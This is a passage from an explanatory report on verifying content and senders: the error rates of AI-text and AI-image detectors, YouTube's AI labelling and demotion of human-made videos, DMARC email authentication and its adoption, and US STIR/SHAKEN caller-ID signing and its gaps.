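False-alarm rates this low are hard to measure. Epoch AI found no false alarms in 495 passages, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, puts its rate at roughly one in 10,000, according to 404 Media's *Substackers say new AI detection tool is a witch hunt*. If 1% of texts are AI-written and the tool catches 90% of them, a flag is right 99% of the time at Spero's rate and 60% of the time at 0.6%. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) offers some independent support for Pangram, which still detected AI text well when false alarms were capped at 0.5%, while its competitors' detection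 rates dropped sharply.

### Making do with an unreliable detector

A flag is more likely to be correct when the platform checks videos from a group where fakes are common. Among new accounts that all post the same clip, perhaps half the videos are fake. If a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real videos, 95% of the videos it flags in that group would be fake.

Account behaviour can also justify action by itself. Esports News UK's *Lazy AI moderation is destroying YouTubers' livelihoods after 12m+ accounts deleted* quotes YouTube's support team confirming over 12 million channel terminations in 2025. The team attributed a late-year spike largely to one financial scam and said a single scammer can have hundreds of channels. Account behaviour is much less informative when honest users pass on a fake.

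Adding more content detectors has limited benefit because they tend to fail on the same items. For 37% of the AI images in Yu and colleagues' collection, at least three quarters of the systems classified the image as real.

Hashmi and colleagues propose a detector that can decline to answer. It never calls an image fake. It either certifies the image as authentic or abstains:

1. The software takes a caption of the image and runs an image generator backwards, to find an input that could have produced the image.
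2. It runs the generator forwards from that input and compares the result with the original.
3. If any generator on its list can reproduce the image closely, the software abstains, because anyone with that generator could have made it. If they all fail, it certifies the image.

Hashmi and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 1% of images from the listed generators receive a certificate. The value of a certificate also depends on how many genuine images receive one. They scored 3,000 images from Reddit, and 37% passed at the threshold for a 2022 generator, but at most 2.6% passed at those for 2024 generators. If genuine photographs pass at that lower rate, then among 10,000 images with 100 fakes, about 260 genuine images and one fake receive certificates. A certified image would then have a 0.4% chance of being fake, compared with 1% for the whole set, which is a small gain for a check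 that takes about 12 seconds per image for each generator. Real photographs might pass more often, since the Reddit sample included memes and digital art. The method also cannot cover generators whose makers keep them private.

The remaining option is to have people check what the software flags. The 95% detector would flag 59,000 of a million videos. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 4,900 hours, mostly spent on genuine videos. Looking at the videos would not be enough, since people in Liang and colleagues' study recognised only 53% of the clips from commercial generators as AI-made. A reviewer who has time to trace the original footage or contact the uploader can do better, so human review makes most sense for items that are spreading fast or whose owners dispute a decision.

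### YouTube's automatic labels

YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic AI content since 2024. In May 2026 it began adding the label itself when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use and the creator has not said whether they used AI. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, the label appears below the player on long videos and on top of the picture on Shorts. For animated, unrealistic or slightly altered videos, the disclosure stays in the expanded description. In October the company extended labelling to AI-generated music, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *YouTube labels AI-generated music*.

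Some of these labels are based on stronger evidence than others. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* reports that the system can read C2PA records and SynthID, a hidden watermark that Google embeds in content, but that YouTube has not specified its other methods. Creators cannot remove the label if they used YouTube's own AI tools or if a C2PA record marks the video as fully AI-generated. In other cases, a creator who thinks the system made a mistake can change the disclosure. This makes false alarms easy to correct, but presumably also lets dishonest creators remove accurate labels.

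The label by itself does not affect whether YouTube recommends a video or how it does so, or whether the video can earn money, but other rules do. In July 2026 YouTube tightened its policy on which videos can carry paid advertising. The exclusions include repetitive low-quality videos, emotionally manipulative ones and AI characters discussing sensitive subjects (TechNews, 2026, *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則*). Since May, any adult has been able to request the removal of AI videos that show their face. If YouTube blocks a video over such a claim, the uploader receives no strike and can dispute the claim on four grounds (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*).

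### Errors that nobody announces

Creators can appeal a decision only if they know about it. In 2026, Kurzgesagt, an educational animation channel with more than 25 million subscribers, noticed that one of its videos had performed worse than any since 2013, although viewers were clicking on it and watching for longer than usual. The channel contacted YouTube and learned that automated tools had mistaken its human-made videos for "AI slop", or low-quality mass-produced content (Tagliaferri, *Kurzgesagt accusato erroneamente di creare spazzatura IA da YouTube*, 2026). Kurzgesagt said the error had gradually reduced its reach. YouTube has since corrected the error, at least for now, according to ATDb's *Have you heard?* (2026).

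This does not contradict YouTube's statement about labels, because the fault apparently lay in a separate system for limiting slop. But it shows that a creator can lose viewers to an AI detector without ever seeing a label. A creator with a few thousand subscribers might blame the drop on bad luck, and would have more trouble getting an answer from YouTube. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports similar complaints from people who make videos without showing their faces. YouTube is also testing viewer surveys to identify slop. These resemble the "report spam" button, except that viewers can dislike a video without knowing how it was made.

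These platforms are gatekeepers that many others must go through to reach an audience. They decide what counts as slop or spam, how many false alarms to accept and whom to tell. Outsiders cannot measure the errors of a detector that runs privately inside YouTube as easily as they can test one they can download. YouTube's owner, Google, also makes some of the video generators whose output it has to label.

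People can also use detectors to discredit genuine work. AFP's *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* (2026) describes how pro-government influencers in Hungary made the unfounded claim that AI had written an opposition campaign document, and circulated screenshots from a detector called JustDone as proof. Young and colleagues warn of a subtler version that works even with an accurate detector. Someone feeds a real photograph into an image generator, gets a near-copy, and uses the detector's correct verdict on the copy to cast doubt on the original. They consider a digital signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against such a claim.

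## DMARC: how email senders came to be checked automatically

A mailbox provider can judge a domain by its past mail only if that mail came from the domain. For decades, providers could not tell whether it had, because SMTP, the 1980s protocol that carries email between servers, lets a sender put any address on the "From" line. Spoofing, or sending something under an identity the sender has no right to use, took almost no skill. Engineers later added three checks, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, which together let software verify the domain on the From line (the part of the address after the @ sign). Domain owners publish their settings for these checks openly, so researchers can count who uses them.

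### SPF, DKIM and the alignment test

An email carries two sender addresses, much as a paper letter can have one on the envelope and another on the letterhead. Servers return undeliverable mail to the envelope address, while the recipient normally sees only the From address. The two often match, but they don't have to. *Forward Pass* (Liu, Akiwate et al., 2023) explains that legitimate forwarding can produce a mismatch as easily as phishing can.

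SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks whether the server delivering a message is allowed to send mail for the domain in the message's envelope address. The domain's owner publishes a list of allowed servers in the DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names, and the receiving server checks whether the delivering server is on it.

DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) uses a digital signature, like the one on the roofing firm's email to Marta. The sending server signs the message and names the domain whose public key verifies the signature. The receiving server fetches the key from that domain's DNS entry. DKIM needs no certificate authority, because only someone who controls the DNS entry can publish a key there.

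Neither SPF nor DKIM compares the domain it verifies with the one on the From line. A thief can register a domain, list a server for it, sign with its key and still write the roofing firm's address on the From line. Both checks will pass, but for the thief's domain, which Marta never sees.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) adds the missing comparison, known as the alignment test. A message passes DMARC if either SPF or DKIM passes for a domain that matches the From domain. By default the match is "relaxed", so mail.roofer.example matches roofer.example. A domain owner can choose a "strict" match, which requires identical domains. However, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current standard, says that nearly all owners find the relaxed setting sufficient.

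Suppose the firm owns roofer.example and a thief owns thief.example. Each sends Marta an email asking for payment:

| | Genuine email | Spoofed email |
|---|---|---|
| From address that Marta sees | billing@roofer.example | billing@roofer.example |
| Domain in the envelope address | roofer.example | thief.example |
| SPF: is the server on that domain's list? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the envelope domain match the From domain? | Yes | No |
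| DKIM: is there a valid signature? | Yes, by roofer.example | Yes, by thief.example |
| Does the signing domain match the From domain? | Yes | No |
| DMARC result | Pass | Fail |

How Marta's provider handles the thief's email depends partly on the policy the firm has published, though the provider makes the final decision. With *none*, the firm expresses no preference, and the provider handles the email as it would without the policy. With *quarantine*, the firm asks providers to treat failing mail as suspicious, which usually means putting it in the spam folder. With *reject*, it asks them to refuse the email, so Marta never receives it. Only *quarantine* and *reject* count as enforcement, which means a rule that sets a consequence for items that fail the check.

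Länge, Ballreich and colleagues point out in *From Matrix to Metrics* that, with DKIM alone, a missing signature may only mean that the sender does not use DKIM. A firm that publishes a DMARC reject policy removes this doubt for its domain by declaring that all its genuine mail passes.

The firm first has to find out whether this is true. Participating providers send domain owners regular reports, ideally every day, on which servers have sent mail in their name and whether it passed. The firm may learn that a thief is using its address, or that its own invoicing service has been sending mail that fails. Herr and Levine advise domains with ordinary users to spend at least a month on the "none" policy, then an equally long period on "quarantine", before considering "reject".

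### How forwarding breaks the check

Some genuine mail fails a check even when the sender has done everything correctly. Suppose Marta gave the firm her old university address, which forwards to her Gmail account. The university's server is not on the firm's list, so SPF fails. If the university leaves the message unchanged, the DKIM signature remains valid and the email still passes DMARC. The standard therefore requires domains with a reject policy to sign their mail and not rely on SPF alone.

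Mailing lists are harder to accommodate. If the roofer writes to a trade association's list, the list's software may add a footer, which invalidates the signature. It also sends the copies from its own envelope address, so SPF passes for the association's domain, not the roofer's. Neither check then passes for the domain in the From line. If the roofer's policy is reject, other members' providers may refuse the message, and the list's software may treat those members' addresses as dead and unsubscribe them.

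List operators responded by rewriting the From line, often to show the list's own address. The message then passes DMARC, but recipients no longer see the author's real address as the sender. Engineers have worked for a decade on better alternatives, including ARC (Authenticated Received Chain), but Herr and Levine report that none is in wide use.

The DMARC standard therefore advises against reject for domains whose users might post to mailing lists. It also forbids providers from refusing a message solely because the policy is reject, though its editors concede that few receivers take such precautions and that their advice is unlikely to change this. Länge and colleagues instead recommend that every domain owner work towards reject. The right choice depends on what the domain is for. A bank loses very little by setting reject on a domain it uses only for account statements, while a university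 whose researchers use mailing lists every day would lose more.

Attackers could also exploit forwarding, and may have done so. Liu and colleagues tested 20 forwarding services and found that they could deliver forged email in the name of tens of thousands of domains, including the US State Department's. One weakness came from shared servers. An organisation that hosts its mail with Microsoft's Outlook service typically puts Outlook's servers on its SPF list, but those servers also handle mail for other customers. An attacker could have an Outlook account forward a forged message, and Outlook would rewrite the envelope address to match the From line. The forgery then arrived from an approved server with matching addresses. Liu and colleagues reported the problems to the providers. They also point out that careless forwarding harms recipients further along rather than the company that permits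 it, so that company has little reason to fix it.

### From a voluntary standard to a condition of delivery

A group of companies including Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and PayPal launched DMARC in January 2012. In April 2014 Yahoo published a reject policy for yahoo.com, and AOL did the same for its domain later that month. Millions of ordinary people used these addresses, some of them on mailing lists, so list operators had to adopt workarounds quickly.

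Most domain owners had not adopted DMARC by late 2017. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (Hu and Wang, 2018) found valid DMARC records on 4.6% of the million most popular domains in October 2017, up from 1.1% in 2015. Only 0.6% had a reject policy and 0.5% a quarantine policy.

That same month, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to adopt DMARC. The directive, CISA's *BOD 18-01*, gave them 90 days to publish a policy of at least "none", with an address for reports, and one year to move to "reject". Agencies also had to report their progress every 30 days. According to eWEEK's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies*, the security company Agari found that 34% of agencies had adopted DMARC in November 2017, 47% in December and 81% later. Agari sells products in this field, but it based its counts on public records that anyone could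 check.

Other senders came under pressure from gatekeepers. In 2022 Gmail began requiring some form of authentication for mail sent to its users, and Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, reports that the number of unauthenticated messages they received then fell by 75%. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced stricter rules for bulk senders, to start in February 2024. Under Google's version, anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts has to:

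- set up both SPF and DKIM, and align at least one of them with the From line
- publish a DMARC record, for which a policy of none is enough
- offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing emails
- keep the rate at which users report its mail as spam below 0.3%

A domain that reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently. Google phased in the penalties and said it would not enforce the DMARC record requirement before June 2024. Microsoft introduced similar rules in May 2025. It also accepts a DMARC policy of "none", although it recommends "reject". In November 2025 Gmail began stepping up enforcement, and Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* warns that Gmail may temporarily or permanently reject mail that breaks the rules.

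DMARC's specification was only informational until May 2026, when the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, put the protocol on its standards track as RFC 9989. By then, the large mailbox providers had been requiring DMARC for about two years, so formal approval played little part in its spread.

Google and Microsoft could impose such rules because so much mail goes to them. Gmail alone has more than 2.5 billion users, and a shop cannot realistically ask its customers to switch providers. The two companies also run email for many other organisations. In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin analysed records from the million most popular domains on 18 July 2026. Of those set up to receive mail, 21.8% used Google's service for organisations, 16.8% used Microsoft's, and 1.9% used the next largest named provider. The share running their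 own mail server had fallen from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4%.

This concentration makes a check easier to introduce, but a fault or a poorly chosen rule at one company then affects a large share of the world's organisations. People who run small mail servers already find it hard to satisfy the big providers. Sean Kamath, who runs two servers for family members, complained in a comment on Berezin's article that Google usually marks their mail as spam, and he feared that a stricter DMARC policy would make this worse.

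### Publishing a policy without enforcing it

Google's own figures suggest that the 2024 rules had a large effect. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites figures Google released in October 2024, which show that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, that the drop that year was 265 billion messages, and that 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. If the first two figures cover the same period, about 140 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived.

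An unauthenticated message can be legitimate, however. If a newsletter with a million subscribers adds a DKIM signature, the count of unauthenticated messages falls by a million per issue without any reduction in fraud. The figures are good evidence that honest senders did what Google required.

Google did not require enforcement, and most domain owners did not adopt it. In the July 2026 data, 458,467 of the million most popular domains published a DMARC record, but only 46.9% of those applied quarantine or reject to all failing mail. That share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in 30 days. Berezin, who works for a marketing firm but uses data from an academic measurement project, found that 90,746 domains published the same minimal record, apart from an optional final semicolon. The record sets the policy to none and gives no address for reports.

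More than a third of the domains that do not enforce DMARC have those minimal records. Some of the rest may have good reasons to wait, such as users on mailing lists or an invoicing service they have yet to fix. But an owner who receives no reports learns nothing while waiting. Owners seem to have added the minimal records to satisfy Google's checklist. Valimail, which sells DMARC services, also says that most email marketers added a policy of none without reporting in the rush to comply.

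Domains that collect reports are more likely to be moving toward enforcement. Länge and colleagues checked the 100,000 most popular domains daily from April to December 2025. At the start, 19,625 had a policy that gave recipients no protection but listed an address for reports. By December, at least 11% of those had moved to quarantine or reject. Progress across the whole sample was slow, and 89% of domains stayed in the same category over the eight months. The share with the strongest setup, which rejects all failing mail and collects reports, rose from 13.1% to 14.8%.

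Even some policies that look strict leave gaps. An owner can set reject for the main domain and none for its subdomains, which lets a thief write from an invented address such as billing@support.roofer.example. The older specification also let an owner apply a policy to only a percentage of failing mail, which a thief could get around by sending more copies. The 2026 standard removed this option. Owners also make simple mistakes in their records, and Länge and colleagues found 625 invalid ones, including some with the policy misspelt as "quarantinei" or "rnone".

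Homeland Security's federal directive set a deadline for a DMARC policy of "reject", while Google asked only for "none", and in both cases many domain owners did roughly what they had to. The two cases aren't entirely comparable, because a government can give orders to its own agencies, and Google would have caused a great deal of lost mail if it had demanded "reject" from every shop and school at once. Still, Google could have required a reporting address, which it only recommends. Senders could have added one with little effort and used the reports to move to a stricter policy.

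### Why adoption figures differ so much

Published DMARC adoption rates range from under a third of domains to more than nine in ten, mostly because the studies cover different sets of domains. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* reports the vendor Palisade's August 2026 scan of the most popular domains. *Email Authentication 2026*, from another vendor, DMARCguard, covers 5.5 million domains. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) examined 129 organisations in one industry.

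| Sample | Date | Publish DMARC | Enforce, as a share of publishers | Enforce, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top million (Hu and Wang) | Oct 2017 | 4.6% | 22% | 1% |
| Top 100,000 (Länge and colleagues) | Apr 2025 | 56% | 47% | 26% |
| 129 French maritime organisations | Mar 2026 | 71% | 56% | 40% |
| Top million (Berezin) | Jul 2026 | 46% | 47% | 22% |
| 99,300 top domains (Chenard) | Aug 2026 | 58% | 64% | 37% |
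| 5.5 million domains (DMARCguard) | 2026 | 30% | 42% | 13% |

Popular domains adopt DMARC more often, so the adoption rate falls as a sample grows to include less popular ones. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), which scanned 12.8 million domains, also found SPF and DMARC more common among the top million than among the rest. Adoption is higher still among large companies, and DMARCguard cites a rate of 93.8% for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

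Many domains in these samples do not handle email. In Berezin's data, only about 659,000 of the top million are set up to receive it. Chenard found that 89.4% of domains using Microsoft's email service and 80.6% of those using Google's published DMARC, compared with 58.1% of the whole sample. Domains without email still matter, because a thief can put them on a From line too. They are also the easiest to protect, because an owner who sends no mail can publish a reject policy and an SPF record that authorises no servers without risking the loss of genuine messages.

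Researchers also define enforcement differently. Länge and colleagues, for example, do not count a reject policy as enforcement if the policy for subdomains is "none". In their sample, 16.1% of domains had a reject policy, but only 14.7% applied it to subdomains and to all failing mail. That difference is too small to explain why Chenard's enforcement rate is so much higher than theirs. The 16 months between the two counts may explain some of the gap.

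Adoption looks higher when measured by messages rather than domains, because a small number of large senders produce most email. Early Google figures, reported in TechRadar's *Security measures successfully reducing online spam and phishing*, showed that 91.4% of non-spam messages to Gmail came from senders using SPF or DKIM. As late as October 2017, only 45% of the top million domains had a valid SPF record. The share of messages matters more to somebody reading their inbox. Neither average matters much to a small firm worried about a thief using its name, because its protection depends on its own policy and on how its customers' email providers act on that policy.

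The table also shows that about 10,000 of the top million domains enforced a policy in 2017, and about 215,000 did in July 2026. The two studies used different popularity lists, but that can't explain a twentyfold rise. Berezin describes a plateau, which fits recent months better than the decade as a whole.

### Can a thief still use the exact address?

A reject policy works well when the receiving provider checks it. In August 2017 Hu and Wang sent 12 forged emails to accounts they had opened at each of 35 email services. The forged sender addresses used three domains: one without any of the protections, one with a policy of none, and Facebook's, with a policy of reject. Most of the emails were blank or harmless, to make them less likely to trigger spam filters, but one version copied a real phishing attack.

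Of the 35 services, 33 delivered at least one forgery to the inbox, and 30 delivered the phishing email there. But at the 16 services that checked DMARC, only two of the 64 forged Facebook emails reached an inbox, both at Apple's iCloud. Tests with 60 other domains gave broadly similar results, though Facebook's name was harder to forge than most. A DMARC policy of "none" gave much less protection, even at services that had detected the forgery.

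Only nine services displayed a warning when a forgery reached the recipient, and hardly any did so in their mobile apps. When Hu and Wang forged the address of someone in the recipient's contacts, 25 services added that person's photograph, contact card or past emails to the forgery. The Czech provider Seznam marked one forged address as trusted, with a green tick.

These tests are old, and most of the newer evidence comes from companies with products to sell. BetaNews' *Less than eight percent of top domains implement the toughest DMARC protection* reports figures from the vendor EasyDMARC, in which the share of phishing emails accepted in the United States fell from 68.8% in 2023 to 14.2% in 2025. Countries with voluntary guidance or none, such as the Netherlands, showed little or no improvement. The mailbox providers' rules are unlikely to explain that difference, since they apply to Dutch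 senders as well as American ones.

Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* comes closer to measuring harm to users. Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. But Google attributes the fall to all the security features it launched that year, so the sender rules may account for only a small part of it.

Google's alignment requirement may protect some domains that do not enforce DMARC. Bulk senders' direct mail to personal Gmail accounts must pass the alignment test, whatever their DMARC policy, or Google may reject it or send it to spam. In principle, this should also catch mail forged in the name of a large shop whose policy is "none". It would not help the roofing firm, because the firm sends only a few dozen emails a day. The rules also do not cover mail to Google Workspace, the paid service for organisations,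 so a company that receives a forged invoice there depends on the supplier's policy and Google's ordinary filters.

### Lookalike domains, display names and hijacked accounts

DMARC can stop a thief from using roofer.example, but not from registering roofer-billing.example. The thief can publish an SPF list, a DKIM key and a reject policy for the new domain, and emails sent from it will then pass every check. Marta has to notice the different domain herself, as she would with a certificate for a lookalike name.

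A thief can also copy the firm's name without using its domain. An email address usually comes with a display name, which the sender can choose freely. "Roofer Accounts" can appear in front of an address at any free mailbox provider, and on a phone Marta may see only that name at first. Herr and Levine state that display names and visually similar domains are outside DMARC's scope.

If a thief sends email using an employee's stolen password, the domain is correct, because the email leaves from the firm's own server with the firm's own signature. DMARC also checks only the part of the address after the @ sign, so it cannot show that an email from billing@roofer.example came from the billing department. The firm's server setup determines whether someone with an apprentice's password can send email as the owner.

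In all these cases, Marta or her provider's spam filter still has to judge the message, and AI helps the attacker write a convincing one. Security Magazine reports that the security company Darktrace analysed 17.8 million phishing emails from the first half of 2024 and found that 62% passed DMARC.

An email from a lookalike domain passes DMARC because the attacker owns the domain, so the magazine's headline is wrong to say that these emails can "bypass" the check. Darktrace's 62% is also a poor measure of whether DMARC works, because the share of phishing emails that pass rises when providers block forgeries. Suppose attackers send 1,000 phishing emails, half with a forged domain and half from domains they own. If nobody enforces DMARC, all 1,000 arrive and 50% of them pass. If providers use DMARC to block 450 of the forgeries, 550 emails arrive and 91% of them pass. To interpret the 62%,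 we would need to know how many emails providers had blocked before Darktrace counted.

### Did attackers simply move elsewhere?

Critics predicted from the start that attackers would get around DMARC. Less than two weeks after the federal directive, Small Wars Journal's *A Maginot Line in Cyberspace* (2017) compared DMARC to the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. The article described DMARC as a good step, but one that attackers routinely got past.

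Lookalike domains are easy to obtain, which makes this plausible, and Darktrace's figure is consistent with it. But lookalike domains might have been just as common without DMARC. Showing that attackers moved would require counting both forged and lookalike emails before and after a domain began enforcing DMARC, which none of the measurements described here does.

Even if every attacker switched, the defenders would gain something. The thief has to buy a domain, which filters may distrust because it is new, and the real firm can ask the registrar to shut it down. Marta also has a chance of noticing that the address is wrong, which she wouldn't have if the thief had perfectly forged the firm's address. These gains are modest, especially against a thief who needs to fool only one person, and the recipient again has to do part of the checking.

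It is fair to call DMARC a formality for domains that publish a policy of "none" and never read their reports. For the roughly 215,000 popular domains that enforce a policy, the evidence suggests that thieves can rarely use their exact addresses, though only at providers that honour the policy. The roofing firm can get the same protection by signing its mail, fixing any problems its reports reveal and then changing one word in its DNS record. Even then, it would be wise for the firm to tell customers to telephone before paying into a new account.

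## Caller ID signing in the United States: a legal mandate with gaps

Phoning the roofing firm is a good check if Marta dials a number she already has, but a call that seems to come from the firm is a poor one, because a caller can fake the number on her screen as a thief can fake an email's From line. In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring American phone companies to sign the numbers on their calls using a system called STIR/SHAKEN. Caller ID signing therefore had a legal deadline from the start, whereas DMARC spread mainly because large mailbox providers demanded it. More than five years after that deadline, only about 55% of calls arrive with a signature, according to one industry count, and some signatures are attached to numbers the caller had no right to use.

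### One signed call

Suppose the roofing firm rings Marta, and every phone company (carrier) on the route uses internet-based, or IP, equipment.

1. The firm's carrier chooses an attestation level, A, B or C, depending on how much it knows about the caller. It has the firm's identity on file and assigned the number itself, so it chooses A.
2. Its software writes a short record with the firm's number, Marta's number, the time and the level, and signs it with the carrier's secret key. The record travels in the message that sets up the call, along with a link to the carrier's certificate.
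3. Any carriers in between pass the record on unchanged.
4. Marta's carrier fetches the certificate, confirms that an approved authority issued it, and verifies the signature.
5. Marta's carrier can use the result in the software that decides whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it. It may also show a mark on her phone.

The signature belongs to the carrier, not to the roofer. Marta's carrier learns that a particular phone company vouches for the number. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, decides which carriers may sign. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, sets out what the levels mean in the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules that it released in May 2026:

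- A (full): the carrier put the call onto the IP network, can identify the customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number.
- B (partial): the carrier put the call onto the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the link to the number.
- C (gateway): the carrier cannot vouch for the caller, for example because the call came from abroad.

A call with a B or C attestation may be legitimate. If a roofer gets its number from one company and places its calls through another, the second company knows the roofer but may have no record of the number. A carrier that sells its service through a reseller knows the reseller but often not the person calling.

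### The same call over an older network

If one carrier in the middle still uses an older, non-IP network, the signed record is lost because that network cannot carry it. When the call returns to an IP network, the next carrier receives the number without a signature, and Marta's carrier cannot tell this call from one that was never signed.

Current rules require an intermediate carrier to sign an unsigned domestic call only if it receives the call directly from the originating carrier. A signature lost later in the route may therefore never be replaced. Even when an intermediate carrier signs a call, it can give only a C-level attestation, because it did not originate the call.

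Some carriers may deliberately send calls over non-IP routes, where the calls lose their signatures. ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, told the FCC that scammers' calls are deliberately routed this way to remove the signatures. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, told the FCC in 2025 that carriers choosing such routes could claim to follow the signing rules while remaining unaccountable for their calls. Intent is hard to prove because honest carriers also use older networks when those are the cheapest route.

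### A deadline with exceptions

The TRACED Act of 2019 required signing only where it was technically possible. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2020) set a deadline of 30 June 2021 for the IP parts of carriers' networks. For the non-IP parts, carriers could either upgrade or work towards another way of authenticating calls, and the second option did not require them to authenticate any calls.

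The FCC also gave carriers with 100,000 or fewer lines two more years, until June 2023. It later cut the extension to one year for small carriers without their own network equipment, after finding that these carriers were likely sources of illegal robocalls (automated calls, usually with a recorded message).

Few carriers still rely on hardship extensions. FCC staff found that 338 filings, about 3% of those in the agency's database, claimed the extension for carriers that cannot get permission to sign. Most of these filings gave a reason that belonged to a different exemption. Only nine carriers claimed the other extension, which is for small satellite services.

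The law's own exception for non-IP networks matters much more. In April 2025 the FCC proposed requiring carriers to upgrade these networks or adopt a non-IP form of authentication within two years, according to the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*. That proposal was still pending in May 2026. When the FCC asked in 2025 how well the system worked, eight responses cited non-IP networks as a problem and five cited improper A-level attestations, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*.

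### How many calls arrive signed

Signatures are common on calls between the largest carriers. TNS, which sells call-analysis services, reports in *SIM Boxing and Other Evolving Tactics Exploit Non-IP Traffic* (2025) that 84% of calls between seven top carriers had signatures in the first half of 2025, compared with 21% of calls that started with smaller carriers. The top carriers' share has barely changed since 2023, when it was 85% (TNS, 2024).

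Among calls reaching TransNexus' customers, which are hundreds of carriers and other phone services, the share arriving with a signature fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025. It recovered to 44.4% by December, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports 54.8%, the highest share TransNexus has recorded. The FCC's May 2026 proposal cited the fall to 38% as a sign that the problem might be getting worse, but the latest figures suggest improvement.

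The two companies measure different sets of calls. TNS's 84% covers calls that pass directly between large carriers, which mostly have modern networks. TransNexus's customers receive calls from carriers of all sizes, and some of those calls have lost their signatures on the way. Neither figure is a national average, and Marta's experience depends on which carriers she and her callers use.

TransNexus also reports how many calls at each level it identified as robocalls in August 2026. The last column of this table can be calculated from the other two.

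| Level | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls at this level | Share of signed robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 39% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 16% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 45% |

The first column adds up to 47.5%, not 54.8%, and TransNexus does not explain the difference, so the last column is approximate. The levels still carry some information, since a call with a C was about five times as likely to be a robocall as one with an A. But if a carrier had blocked every call with a C, 92% of the calls it blocked would not have been robocalls. About two in five signed robocalls had an A, the highest level.

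### Vouching for a paying customer

Carriers earn money from the calls they carry, and an A-level attestation can help those calls get past blocking software. If the calls are fraudulent, the people who answer them bear the loss. Numeracle, which sells caller-verification services, told the FCC that carriers are paid for "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". Under the technical standard, each carrier decides what counts as a legitimate right to a number, and concern for its reputation is meant to keep it honest.

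In 2024 the FCC found that the carrier Lingo Telecom had given A-level attestation to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that played an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance that the customer was entitled to use the numbers.

Calls that display invalid numbers are the clearest evidence that this goes beyond one carrier. Nobody has a right to use an invalid number, so giving one of these calls an A is always wrong. In TNS's data for the first half of 2025, certain top carriers gave an A to about 8% of these calls, and smaller carriers gave an A to 57%. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. That result is harder to interpret because a carrier that gives a B has not vouched for the number.

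In one paragraph the FCC says the primary cause of improper attestations is that the standards are too vague, and in the next it says the main driver is dishonest carriers. Clearer rules would do little about dishonest carriers. The errors by top carriers suggest that vagueness or carelessness plays some part. But the telecoms company ZipDX found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed, while the FCC's database lists more than 10,000 providers. That concentration suggests that some carriers tolerate or welcome customers who make illegal calls.

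The FCC also worries that carriers might sell higher attestation levels, or threaten customers with lower ones unless they buy another product. It has asked for evidence of whether this happens and how often. Even a carrier that doesn't charge separately for an A-level attestation has a conflict of interest, because it may lose the customer if it refuses to give one.

Other carriers on the route can have a similar motive, because they earn money by passing calls on. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that carriers continued to accept scam calls from a provider called SK Teleco after investigators had repeatedly told them where the calls came from.

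### Tracing and blocking

STIR/SHAKEN signatures can help investigators trace illegal calls even if the people who answer the phone never see them. Investigators traditionally start with the carrier that delivered the call and ask each carrier in turn where it got the call. If the signature has survived, it identifies the carrier that signed the call, and investigators can go directly to that carrier. ZipDX reports that the originating carrier had signed the call in about 65% of traces. Even a false A-level attestation is useful, because it identifies the company that gave it.

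The FCC can then order other carriers to stop accepting a company's calls. In September 2026 it cut off 14 providers for breaking robocall rules (FCC, 2026). In November it cut off eight more that had ignored multiple tracing requests, which carriers must answer within 24 hours (Telecompaper, *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations*, 2026). If so few carriers are responsible for most illegal calls, removing them could greatly reduce those calls. But their owners can start again under another name, so the FCC wants carriers to find out who owns the companies that send them calls and what names those companies have used in the past three years.

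Signatures also help blocking software, partly because the software can learn which carriers to distrust. In August 2026, TransNexus identified 7.8% of all calls signed at level C as robocalls, but 69% of the level-C calls signed by the ten carriers with the highest robocall rates. The 69% figure overstates how well a filter could do, because TransNexus chose the ten carriers using the same month's data, and a filter would have to rely on an earlier list. Still, it suggests that the signer's name can be more informative than the level. Email filters use a domain's reputation similarly.

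The software can also penalise honest callers. Convo, which provides a video relay service for deaf people, told the FCC that its carrier planned to give its users' calls a C attestation. Convo feared that other carriers would then block those calls or mark them as spam.

### Have robocalls and losses fallen?

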